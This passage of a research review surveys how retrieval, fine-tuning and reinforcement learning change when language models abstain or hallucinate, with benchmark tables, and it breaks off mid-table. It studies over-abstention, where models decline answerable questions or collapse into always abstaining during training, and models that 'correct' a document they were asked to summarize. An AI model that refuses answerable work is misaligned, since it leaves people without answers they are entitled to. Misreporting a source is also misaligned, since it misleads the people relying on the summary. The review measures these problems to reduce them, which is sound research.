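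These results are compatible with those of Joren and colleagues, who found that retrieval makes models abstain less on questions that have answers. Thakur and colleagues also found this, with attempts at such questions rising from 91% to 97%, and found more abstention only on unanswerable questions. In 33 configurations, a single search raised both correct abstention and the share of answerable questions attempted. A change in the answering threshold would have raised one and lowered the other, so retrieval must have made the models better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. One plausible reason is that retrieved text can make an absence noticeable, as when a list of horse armor includes leather, iron, gold and diamond but not copper.

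The evidence comes from one video game's wiki. Documents with more errors or less regular updates may show a model less clearly what is missing.

### More searching, less abstaining

In DeclineCraft, iterative retrieval, which should help most when the first search fails, significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of 40 configurations and raised it in none. Correct abstention fell most for OLMo 3 32B Think, from 56% to 25%. Average accuracy improved by less than one point.

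One example involves the Sulfur Cube, a *Minecraft* creature that was added after the cutoff and comes in 12 varieties. Without documents, GPT-OSS 120B invented three varieties. After one search, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, treated the two creatures as the same, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

Iterative retrieval adds follow-up queries and gives the model more to read, and both could lower correct abstention. In a comparison of 11 models, correct abstention was 57% with five passages from a single search, 52% with ten passages from a single search, and 45% with iterative retrieval, so having more passages may explain part of the decline. The extra step in which the model judges its retrieved passages may also contribute, but Thakur and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the new queries.

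Whether the extra searches are worthwhile depends on how many questions have no answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer or premise denial loses one point. On the averages in the table, iterative retrieval gains about one point per 100 answerable questions and loses ten points per 100 unanswerable ones. It would raise the total score only if fewer than about one question in 11 were unanswerable.

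More sophisticated methods of searching involved a similar trade. Thakur and colleagues compared several on 12 models, with five passages each time:

| Search method | Correct abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Keyword and embedding search | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Both, with query rewriting and reranking | 49.8% | 71.4% |

In query rewriting, a language model turns the user's question into several shorter queries. Adding rewriting and reranking lowered correct abstention in all 12 models. Most of the drops for individual models were too small to be reliable, and only 3 of the 60 comparisons between the standard method and an alternative were significant, so the consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any single drop. A likely explanation is that better searches return passages closer to the subject, which help when they contain the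 answer but make a wrong answer more likely when they don't. A developer who tested only answerable questions would see the gain in accuracy but not the drop in correct abstention.

### What thinking adds

Thinking had a different side effect, leading many models without retrieval to replace honest abstentions with premise denials. Correct abstention fell by 14 points on average across the 13 models, and from 45% to 7% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thakur and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same question with and without thinking, and found that thinking had turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 premise denials into abstentions. Of all the abstentions lost, 55% became premise denials and the rest became attempted answers.

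If premise denials counted as abstentions, the average would rise by two points instead of falling. So the models became more willing to assert that copper horse armor doesn't exist, but not much more willing to invent a number for it. That distinction matters to a user who can't otherwise tell whether the item is real.

Retrieval made premise denials less common but did not eliminate them. Even with thinking and retrieved passages, Qwen3 32B stated that copper horse armor was not a recognized item. With a single search, thinking had almost no average effect on correct abstention, because the six Qwen3 models gained 12 points on average and the other seven lost 12. Developers therefore can't assume that thinking will either increase or decrease correct abstention in a system with retrieval.

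### Real references, unsupported claims

Answers about *Minecraft* are usually short facts, but many users want longer explanations with sources. In these, retrieval can correct the reference and still leave the claim wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and code. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside coding, the tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then looked for each source and, where possible, read its full text to check whether it supported the claim.

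In one case, a model's output cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge. But according to the paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time. A judge that only checked whether the reference existed would have missed the error.

The following rates are the share of checked claims that failed or, for coding, the share of responses with at least one invented package, function or similar error, so they are not comparable with the *W*/(*W* + *A*) rate.

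| | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search greatly reduced errors on research and medical questions, but GPT-5.2's error rate rose by two points on legal questions and Opus's rose by three points on code. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so increases this small could be due to chance.

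On research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how many references were themselves faulty, either because the work did not exist or because the citation was wrong. They count a claim as hallucinated if its reference is faulty or does not support it. Subtracting the faulty references from the total therefore leaves the claims that cite a real source which does not support them:

| Research questions | Faulty reference | Real reference, unsupported claim |
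|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

For GPT-5.2, almost all of the improvement came from better references, and real sources that did not support the claim remained about as common as before. For Opus, web search halved these as well. Opus cited more encyclopedia pages than GPT-5.2 and fewer research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so GPT-5.2 may often have cited papers it had not read in full. The results also depend on an imperfect automated judge, which agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two annotators agreed with each other on 93%.

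Errors also carried over between turns. Hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on in every area except coding. Between 4% and 20% of the faulty references in models' first answers to research questions appeared again later. These figures come from models without web search, but any system that feeds its own answers back into the conversation runs a similar risk.

In a separate test of short questions without search, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. This fits the earlier evidence that an unfamiliar name can prompt a model to abstain. A system that searches only when the model seems unsure could therefore skip the search on obscure real subjects, where it would be most useful.

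### Ignoring or overruling the documents

The errors described so far have mostly been answers that went beyond the documents. A model can also abstain when the documents contain the answer. In DeclineCraft, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained when a player asked which creature scares off cave spiders, although the top passage named armadillos.

LIT-RAGBench measures how often this happens. Itai and colleagues wrote 54 answerable questions about fictional companies, products and people, so that models had to rely on the passages. They turned each one into an unanswerable question by removing the passages that held the answer, and added six more with contradictory or incomplete passages. They also translated the whole set from Japanese into English.

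Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining, with 95% of the abstention questions correct in Japanese and 97% in English, but it also abstained on an average of 26% of the answerable questions. GPT-4.1 mini abstained on only 3% of the answerable questions, but got just 78% and 87% of the abstention questions right. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both measures, with 60% and 83% correct and 21% over-abstention. GPT-5 got 90% and 93% correct with 6.5% over-abstention, so good abstention does not require heavy over-abstention. The test is too small to rank the models precisely, and Claude abstained on 8 of the 54 answerable questions in Japanese but 20 of the same 54 in English.

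Instructions can also cause over-abstention, as in the earlier DeclineCraft example, where a prompt restricted models to the supplied text. With that prompt and a single passage, models declined 33–78% of a sample of answerable questions, compared with 5–19% under the standard prompt. For more than half of those questions, the passage did not contain the answer, so models were often following the instruction when they declined.

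Models can also contradict a document they are supposed to report. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student essay that describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. If a teacher wants a summary and the model changes this to a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, the summary misreports what the student wrote, even though the new description is correct.

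To measure this, Li and colleagues replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with plausible but wrong ones and had models summarize the altered texts. GPT-4o restored the original name in just over 5% of cases, about twice as often as the smaller GPT-4o mini. The larger Llama models also restored names more often than the smaller ones, probably because they know more facts they can use to "correct" a text. GPT-4o's rate was 12% for names in the first quarter of a text and 1% for names in the last quarter.

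The study did not include systems with retrieval, where the same behavior could do more damage. In the experiment, the model's memory was right and the document was wrong. But when a company supplies newer documents because the model's knowledge is out of date, "correcting" them from memory would replace true statements with outdated ones.

An instruction to use only the supplied text roughly halved the unwanted corrections by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It resembles the instruction that made models decline so many answerable DeclineCraft questions. Neither study measured both effects, but a developer who adopts such a prompt to make summaries more faithful should check whether it also makes the model decline answerable questions.

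### When retrieval removes errors

Retrieval removes an error when a passage states the answer and the model would otherwise have guessed. It can also turn a guess into an abstention, as it did for most models in DeclineCraft. It is more likely to replace one kind of error with another when the search returns something close to the answer but not the answer. The model may then borrow a fact about a similar item, or cite a real paper for something the paper doesn't say. These errors can be harder to catch than the ones they replace, because a reader can catch an invented paper by searching for its title but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the claim.

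Making a system abstain whenever its passages are insufficient would prevent some of these errors, but it would also discard many correct answers. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, because they had learned the answer in training, filled in a missing step, or guessed right. The researchers instead trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from both the sufficiency of the passages and the language model's confidence in its answer. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, when the system answered about 70% of the questions, using both inputs raised accuracy on those questions by more than 5% over using confidence alone. For Gemma 2 27B on Musique, where the model was right only 18% of the time, adding the sufficiency label did not improve accuracy.

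## Fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know"

An error predictor like the one Joren and colleagues built has to run alongside the language model, whereas fine-tuning trains the model itself to decide when to abstain. The standard method comes from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which attributes part of the hallucination problem to ordinary instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some of those answers state facts that the model never learned in pretraining, so imitating them teaches it to answer whether or not it knows the answer.

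### Turning wrong answers into abstentions

A developer asks the model thousands of questions that have reference answers. If the model is right, the developer keeps the reference answer as the training target. If it is wrong, the developer changes the target to "I don't know". Fine-tuning on the whole set should then teach the model to answer what it knows and say "I don't know" to the rest.

Zhang and colleagues mainly used a gentler version, which kept the reference answer in every example and added "I am sure" after it for known questions and "I am unsure" for unknown ones. A model trained this way answers every question and rates each answer, so the developer can decide how sure the model must be before its answer is used. Most later studies replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", so the training sets that threshold.

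To test the ratings, Zhang and colleagues trained three early open models on half the subjects in a dataset and tested them on the other half. They measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are also the correct ones. On the unseen subjects, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. LLaMA 13B's score rose from 64 to 77 on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, but LLaMA 7B's fell from 78 to 75. R-Tuning also did better on an unseen dataset after training on five others, and the team concluded that abstaining is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. But average precision only measures how well a model ranks its answers, not whether it withholds too many of them, as Llama 3 8B did when An and Xu tried the recipe.

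Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, counted what the replacement version gains and loses. They applied it to Gemma 2 9B using TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Before tuning, the model got 77% of the test questions right and 22% wrong, and abstained on 1%. After tuning:

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 64.3% (right) | 13.4% (needless) |
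| Unknown | 6.9% (wrong) | 15.4% (proper) |

Wrong answers fell by 15 points and correct answers by nearly 13. The model needlessly abstained on about 17% of the questions it had known the answers to. Across the eight models in the study, this over-abstention rate ranged from 11% for Llama 3.1 8B to 40% for Qwen2.5 3B.

The problem was worse on questions unlike the training data. The tuned Gemma withheld about 40% of the answers it knew on Natural Questions, a set of search engine queries, and 58% on HotpotQA. A developer who tested only on TriviaQA would have badly underestimated the problem.

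### Why the model abstains too often

A single answer is a poor test of whether a model knows something. Suppose a model gets each of 1,000 questions right 70% of the time. If the developer asks each question once, about 300 will be labeled "unknown", and the model will learn to abstain from them. If the developer asks ten times and requires five right answers, only about 50 will be labeled "unknown". A single answer can also make an unknown question look known. On four-option multiple-choice questions, this would happen a quarter of the time through blind guessing.

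Zhang and colleagues tried a version that ignores whether answers are correct. They asked the model each question ten times and labeled the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unknown. Average precision was higher in eight of 12 comparisons, and all of the losses were on the multiple-choice set.

Mislabeling does more damage when questions resemble each other. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 3 8B's internal representations of known and unknown questions and found that the two groups overlap heavily. Many unknown questions were represented almost identically to a known one, so the model was learning to answer one and abstain from the other with little to tell them apart.

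"I don't know" labels can also become outdated during training. Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama on questions it already answered well, then looked at questions not covered by the training where it had originally given the right option a probability below 50%. That probability rose for 69% of them. A higher probability doesn't always mean a right answer, but some questions do move from unknown to known while their target remains "I don't know".

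Contradictory labels could in principle push a model toward guessing as easily as toward abstaining. A likely reason models shift toward abstaining is that learning to say "I don't know" is easier than learning which questions they can answer. All unknown questions share that one target, while each known question has its own answer, so making the phrase more likely everywhere improves the model's predictions on every unknown question at once. A model that had learned nothing about which questions it can answer would minimize its training error by giving the phrase a probability equal to the fraction of training examples that use it.

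Picking the model's most likely reply also favors "I don't know", because the probability of answering is split among several candidates. If a model puts 40% on "I don't know", 35% on the right answer and 25% on a wrong one, it abstains, even though it puts a total of 60% on answering.

An experiment in *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. They held the training set at 20,000 examples and varied how many had "I don't know" as the target. Raising that number reduced wrong answers but also right ones, especially on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of school science questions. The mix of examples therefore works much like an answering threshold, and An and colleagues infer that this kind of training can't eliminate hallucination and over-abstention together.

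*GRAIT* (2025) describes a way to teach a model when to say "I don't know" without just making it say so more often. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction, called its gradient. The method averages the gradients for learning to say "I don't know" to questions the model can't answer, then subtracts the average for learning to say it to questions the model can answer. This cancels much of the general push toward saying "I don't know" to any question. Abstention examples that push in the remaining direction count more in training.

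### Cleaning the labels

Another approach is to discard doubtful examples. Zhu and colleagues keep the known questions that the model answers most consistently and the unknown ones that it answers least consistently. They also drop unknown questions on which the model improves during the brief trial training. This removes many nearly identical examples with opposite labels, but it tends to leave out questions that the model very consistently gets wrong, which are among the hallucinations most in need of correction.

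An and colleagues look for doubtful examples inside the model. Their method, GeoDe, first uses 10,000 TriviaQA questions to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts whether its answer will be right. The probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activations:

$$d(\mathbf{x})=\frac{|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

Here **x** is the activation vector, **w** and *b* are the probe's learned settings, and *d* is the distance from the boundary. The probe does little better than chance (AUROC below 0.6) in the "gray zone" close to the boundary. GeoDe keeps only the quarter of the remaining training questions farthest from the boundary and labels each one by the side it falls on.

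An and colleagues compared this with R-Tuning in its replacement form, training both on TriviaQA alone. They report two scores from 0 to 100. The answering score is high if the model answers known questions correctly and gives few wrong answers. The abstaining score is high if it abstains on unknown questions and rarely on known ones. For Llama 3 8B:

| | Answering: R-Tuning | Answering: GeoDe | Abstaining: R-Tuning | Abstaining: GeoDe |
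|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-domain) | 77.3 | 80.9 | 71.6 | 73.7 |
| Natural Questions | 47.0 | 54.0 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| SciQ | 69.9 | 81.9 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| SimpleQA | 14.6 | 18.4 | 96.1 | 94.8 |

Outside TriviaQA, the whole gain was in answering, as one would expect if noisy labels had been causing over-abstention. Qwen3 8B gained less. Its combined score, the harmonic mean of the two, rose from 75.0 to 77.6 on TriviaQA and from 58.7 to 61.6 on Natural Questions, but by less than a point on SciQ and SimpleQA.

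An and colleagues got nearly half of GeoDe's gain without a probe by asking Qwen each question ten times and keeping only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. This gave combined scores of 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions. An even simpler baseline instructed the untuned model to abstain when uncertain. It did far worse than R-Tuning on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions it tied with R-Tuning for Llama and beat it by a point for Qwen.

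An and colleagues also gave the tuned models documents that contained the answer, mixed with related passages that did not. In this test, they compared GeoDe with a method that takes its labels from the probe but keeps the gray zone. The probe can read the model's activations just before or just after it answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 63.8% | 36.2% | 0% |
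| R-Tuning | 50.4% | 15.3% | 34.3% |
| Probe before answer, gray zone kept | 63.3% | 16.8% | 19.9% |
| Probe before answer, GeoDe | 49.1% | 11.4% | 39.5% |
| Probe after answer, gray zone kept | 50.0% | 15.7% | 34.3% |
| Probe after answer, GeoDe | 53.4% | 13.0% | 33.6% |

Removing the gray zone improved the rates of both right and wrong answers when the probe read after the answer, but when it read before the answer, removal lowered right answers by 14 points and wrong ones by only 5. An and colleagues rank GeoDe first because their combined score heavily rewards abstaining on questions the model would have got wrong. If right and wrong answers carry equal weight, the early probe with the gray zone left in is the clear winner, since it halved wrong answers with almost no loss of right ones. So discarding ambiguous examples is not a reliable fix, at least in the models of up to 8 billion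 parameters that An and colleagues tested.

### Tuned models on DeclineCraft

A harder test is to give an unfamiliar task to models that other teams have already tuned to abstain. Thakur and colleagues tried three such models on DeclineCraft, their *Minecraft* benchmark, with a single search. Two were Trust-Align models, 3B and 7B, trained on pairs of better and worse replies to answer only from documents and otherwise abstain. The third, Abstain-R1 3B, was trained with reinforcement learning. All three were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 models.

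| | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% | about 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

(The entries marked "about" follow from the published accuracies and attempt rates.)

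Trust-Align 3B learned something about which questions lack an answer, since it declined 89% of those and 56% of answerable ones. But it was poor at choosing which answerable questions to decline. The untuned model had scored 43% on the ones Trust-Align 3B declined, not far below its 49% overall. The remaining answers were hardly more reliable than if answers had been withheld at random.

The loss is partly due to a task mismatch, because DeclineCraft also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge. But the mismatch can't fully explain the loss, because the search nearly always found the needed passage for the answerable questions. A model that followed the documents-only rule well should have attempted far more than 44% of them.

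Abstain-R1 achieved a far better tradeoff between abstaining and answering than Trust-Align, but much of its improvement over the untuned model with a standard prompt came from its own prompt. When Thakur and colleagues gave that prompt to the untuned Qwen2.5 3B, the model correctly abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training therefore increased correct abstention by 12 points and reduced attempts by about 3 points.

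Thakur and colleagues conclude that tuning moves models along the trade-off frontier, not beyond it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without this special tuning, matched Abstain-R1's correct abstention while attempting more questions (78.7%). Their frontier consists of the best results from 40 configurations of other models, many much larger, so it doesn't show what a 3B model could reach by changing its threshold alone. The untuned Qwen was well short of that frontier, and the prompt and training together brought it level with much bigger systems.

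### Training on another model's abstentions

Labeling thousands of questions for every new model is expensive, so developers might hope to reuse one model's data for another. Altinisik and colleagues tested this with a more elaborate kind of example, which they call a verification trace. The model answers a question, answers a second question meant to check the first answer, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question agree, the example ends with that answer. Otherwise, it ends with an abstention. The researchers exclude false answers from the text the model is trained to imitate.

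When each model trained on its own traces, this worked better than the standard recipe. In one version, Gemma 2 9B kept 74.7% right answers, compared with 64.3% under the standard recipe, although wrong answers were slightly more common (10.0% compared with 6.9%). When the traces came from another model, abstention often all but disappeared. The table gives the share of questions on which each model abstained, with a range where the researchers tried several training variants:

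| Model | Untuned | Own traces | Same family | Other family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.7% | 25–38% | 4% (from 9B) | 4% (from Qwen2.5 3B) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.9% | 15–23% | 17% (from 2B) | 1.5% (from Qwen2.5 7B) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.0% | 29–42% | 15% (from 7B) | 4% (from Gemma 2 2B) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 28–32% | 25% (from 3B) | 0.3% (from Gemma 2 9B) |

Altinisik and colleagues suspect that each model family represents uncertainty in its own way, so signals from one don't fit another. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that a large model's data includes confident answers to questions a small model can't answer, and imitating them teaches the small model to guess. That would explain why data passed well from small to large within a family but poorly from large to small. It doesn't fully explain the failures between Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, which had similar scores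 before tuning, unless they know quite different things. Either way, a model needs examples matched to its own knowledge, and a developer who upgrades to a new model can't assume the old abstention data will still work.

### How ordinary examples change abstention

Most fine-tuning data has nothing to do with abstention, but some of it still affects how readily a model abstains. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, searched 64,000 ordinary instruction-tuning examples for the ones that matter most. They used influence functions, which estimate how a behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more:

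$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here *f* measures how likely the model is to give abstaining replies to 300 target questions, *L*(*z*) is its training error on example *z*, and *H* describes the curvature of the total training error. In one high-scoring example, the prompt is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response is a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. In a low-scoring example, the prompt is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response is a vague but confident comparison.

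Luo and colleagues selected 1,600 examples, 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Replacing them with varied abstentions made the models abstain more, while replacing them with cheerful agreement to help made the models abstain less. Rewriting the same number of random examples had a smaller effect.

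Some of the extra abstentions were needless. In OLMo 2 7B, rewriting the low-scoring examples made the model abstain on 63% of unanswerable questions, up from 47%. But the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68%, and its overall accuracy in deciding when to abstain stayed at 70%. The new needless abstentions roughly offset the new correct ones, as one would expect from a change in the threshold for abstaining. The gains were concentrated on the kinds of question in the target set, mainly those with no known answer or a false premise. On questions that left out necessary context, rewriting influential examples was often less effective than rewriting random ones.

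Unlike the verification traces, these examples remained useful across model families. Examples selected using a ranking from OLMo 2 1B generally changed abstention more than random ones did in OLMo 2 7B, Qwen3.5 2B and Gemma 3 4B. The likely reason for the difference is that nobody can answer most of the target questions, so every model should abstain on them, whereas whether to abstain on a trivia question depends on what each model knows.

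## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention and calibration

The "I don't know" labels used in fine-tuning go out of date as the model learns. Reinforcement learning instead scores answers the model writes during training, so the score reflects the model's current abilities. What the model learns depends on the scoring rule, and a rule that discourages one kind of error can encourage another.

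Most recent studies use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward, *r*ᵢ, with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage, *A*ᵢ, is positive and less likely if it is negative. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its original behavior.

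### Binary and ternary rewards

The usual reward for training models to reason is binary, with one score for a correct answer and a lower score for everything else. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a binary reward of +1 or −1 with the ternary reward described earlier, which differs only in scoring abstentions 0.

Suppose the model samples two replies to a question, one an abstention and the other a wrong answer. Under the binary reward, both score −1, so both have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Under the ternary reward, they score 0 and −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

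Groups of four show how the effect depends on the question:

| Sampled replies | Reward | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Ternary | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | Binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Ternary | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3 right, 1 abstention | Binary | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |
| | Ternary | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |

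The ternary reward always gives an abstention zero, but training encourages abstaining on questions where the model's attempts mostly fail and discourages it where they mostly succeed. By the threshold rule described earlier, the break-even point is a 50% chance of being right.

### What TruthRL gains and gives up

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the percentages of questions Llama got right and wrong. Llama abstained on the rest.

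| | Untrained: right / wrong | Binary: right / wrong | Ternary: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without retrieval** | | | |
| CRAG | 40.1 / 44.5 | 42.8 / 57.2 | 38.7 / 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 43.9 / 49.2 | 47.4 / 52.6 | 43.8 / 30.9 |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 / 53.9 | 40.2 / 59.8 | 33.2 / 18.9 |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 / 64.7 | 16.4 / 83.6 | 8.2 / 16.0 |
| **With retrieval** | | | |
| CRAG | 48.8 / 43.5 | 60.3 / 39.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 |
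| Natural Questions | 44.9 / 50.7 | 59.5 / 40.5 | 53.7 / 24.9 |
| HotpotQA | 44.6 / 49.0 | 62.9 / 37.0 | 52.3 / 14.9 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 / 73.0 | 26.1 / 73.7 | 15.0 / 15.9 |

The binary reward gave the highest accuracy on every test but almost eliminated abstention. With retrieval, the ternary-trained model gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the binary-trained model. The extra abstentions therefore fell mainly on questions the binary-trained model would have got wrong, even though only about half of its answers were wrong. The comparison doesn't show whether the binary-trained model could have done as well by withholding its least confident answers.

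With retrieval, Llama trained with the ternary reward had higher accuracy and fewer wrong answers than the untrained Llama. Without retrieval, its accuracy was about one point lower. Qwen's average accuracy without retrieval fell further, from 22.7% to 18.6%, though its wrong answers also fell, from 61.4% to 12.9%.

Wei and colleagues also identified in advance the questions that the model failed in all 256 attempts, and rewarded abstention on those. This did not improve on the plain ternary reward, probably because the labels stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

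Changing the reward for abstention moves the threshold. These are Llama's results on CRAG with retrieval, with accuracy worked out from the other published figures:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of zero for abstaining because it gives the best score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score also counts an abstention as zero, which favors the zero reward. If an abstention counted as half a point, the +0.5 reward would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

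### Making the threshold adjustable

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for errors on logic puzzles and got a range of models, from bold to cautious. This approach requires a separate training run for each level of risk. A single model that responds to a threshold stated in the prompt would be more convenient, but it is hard to train. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried giving each training question a random threshold and setting the penalty to match, but reports that the trained model's rates of abstention and hallucination hardly responded to the stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a training method, RLEC, to solve this problem.

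*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the reward to each question. It estimates the model's success rate, *p*, from its sampled attempts and adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of abstaining. The paper presents this as an alternative to a fixed threshold of 0.5, but the added term is positive when *p* is below 0.5 and negative when it is above, so it strengthens the incentives on either side of the threshold without moving it. In a single training run, TIAR decided when to abstain better than the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets.

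### When abstention takes over

Suppose a model gets 30% of its training questions right. Under the ternary reward, it averages −0.4 per question if it answers everything and zero if it always abstains. It would do better by answering only the questions it is likely to get right, but, as in fine-tuning, a general habit of abstaining is easier to learn. *KARL* (2026) shows that models develop this habit early in training and often end up abstaining on every question. Once all the replies in a group are abstentions, they have the same reward and an advantage of zero, so they provide no training signal to correct the habit.

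The KL penalty should pull the model back toward its original behavior. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may fail to. Let σ be the model's probability of answering, *v* the log-odds of answering, and *v*₀ their starting value. The strength of the pull is proportional to

$$\sigma(1-\sigma)\,(v-v_0)$$

The reward's gradient contains the same factor, σ(1 − σ), which is close to zero when the model almost never answers, so both gradients shrink together. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.4 toward zero, which a developer monitoring it would see as steady improvement.

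Che and colleagues found that, within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. Their proof covers a simplified system in which one shared control determines whether the system answers, and its assumptions don't hold for an ordinary language model.

GRPO can also erase the penalty that a developer chose for wrong answers. In a group of eight replies with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it loses 1 point or 9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. When nearly all replies are abstentions, every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. A model meant to be very cautious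 would be trained toward too low a threshold on the few questions it still tries.

A developer can estimate the risk of collapse before training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that pay *b* for a reply nobody checks, such as "I don't know", *r* for a correct attempt and nothing for a failed one. If attempts succeed with probability *p*, they should survive training when

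$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

Adding one point to every ternary reward gives *b* = 1 and *r* = 2 without changing any advantage, so the condition becomes *p* > 0.5. Bottman and Oblomkov tested their rule in seven settings, including grade-school mathematics with a model that got 70% of its attempts right. No run above the limit collapsed. Some runs slightly below it also avoided collapse, because training raised the success rate before the unchecked reply could replace the attempts.

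The reward for abstaining can also vary during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, gives a smaller reward for abstaining on questions that the model usually gets right and subtracts a further penalty that changes from batch to batch. Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training. Their model must answer every question and state its confidence, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers after training.

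### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward of this kind, called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

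$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$$

This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA with this reward and, separately, with a binary one. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and AUROC again measures discrimination:

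| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
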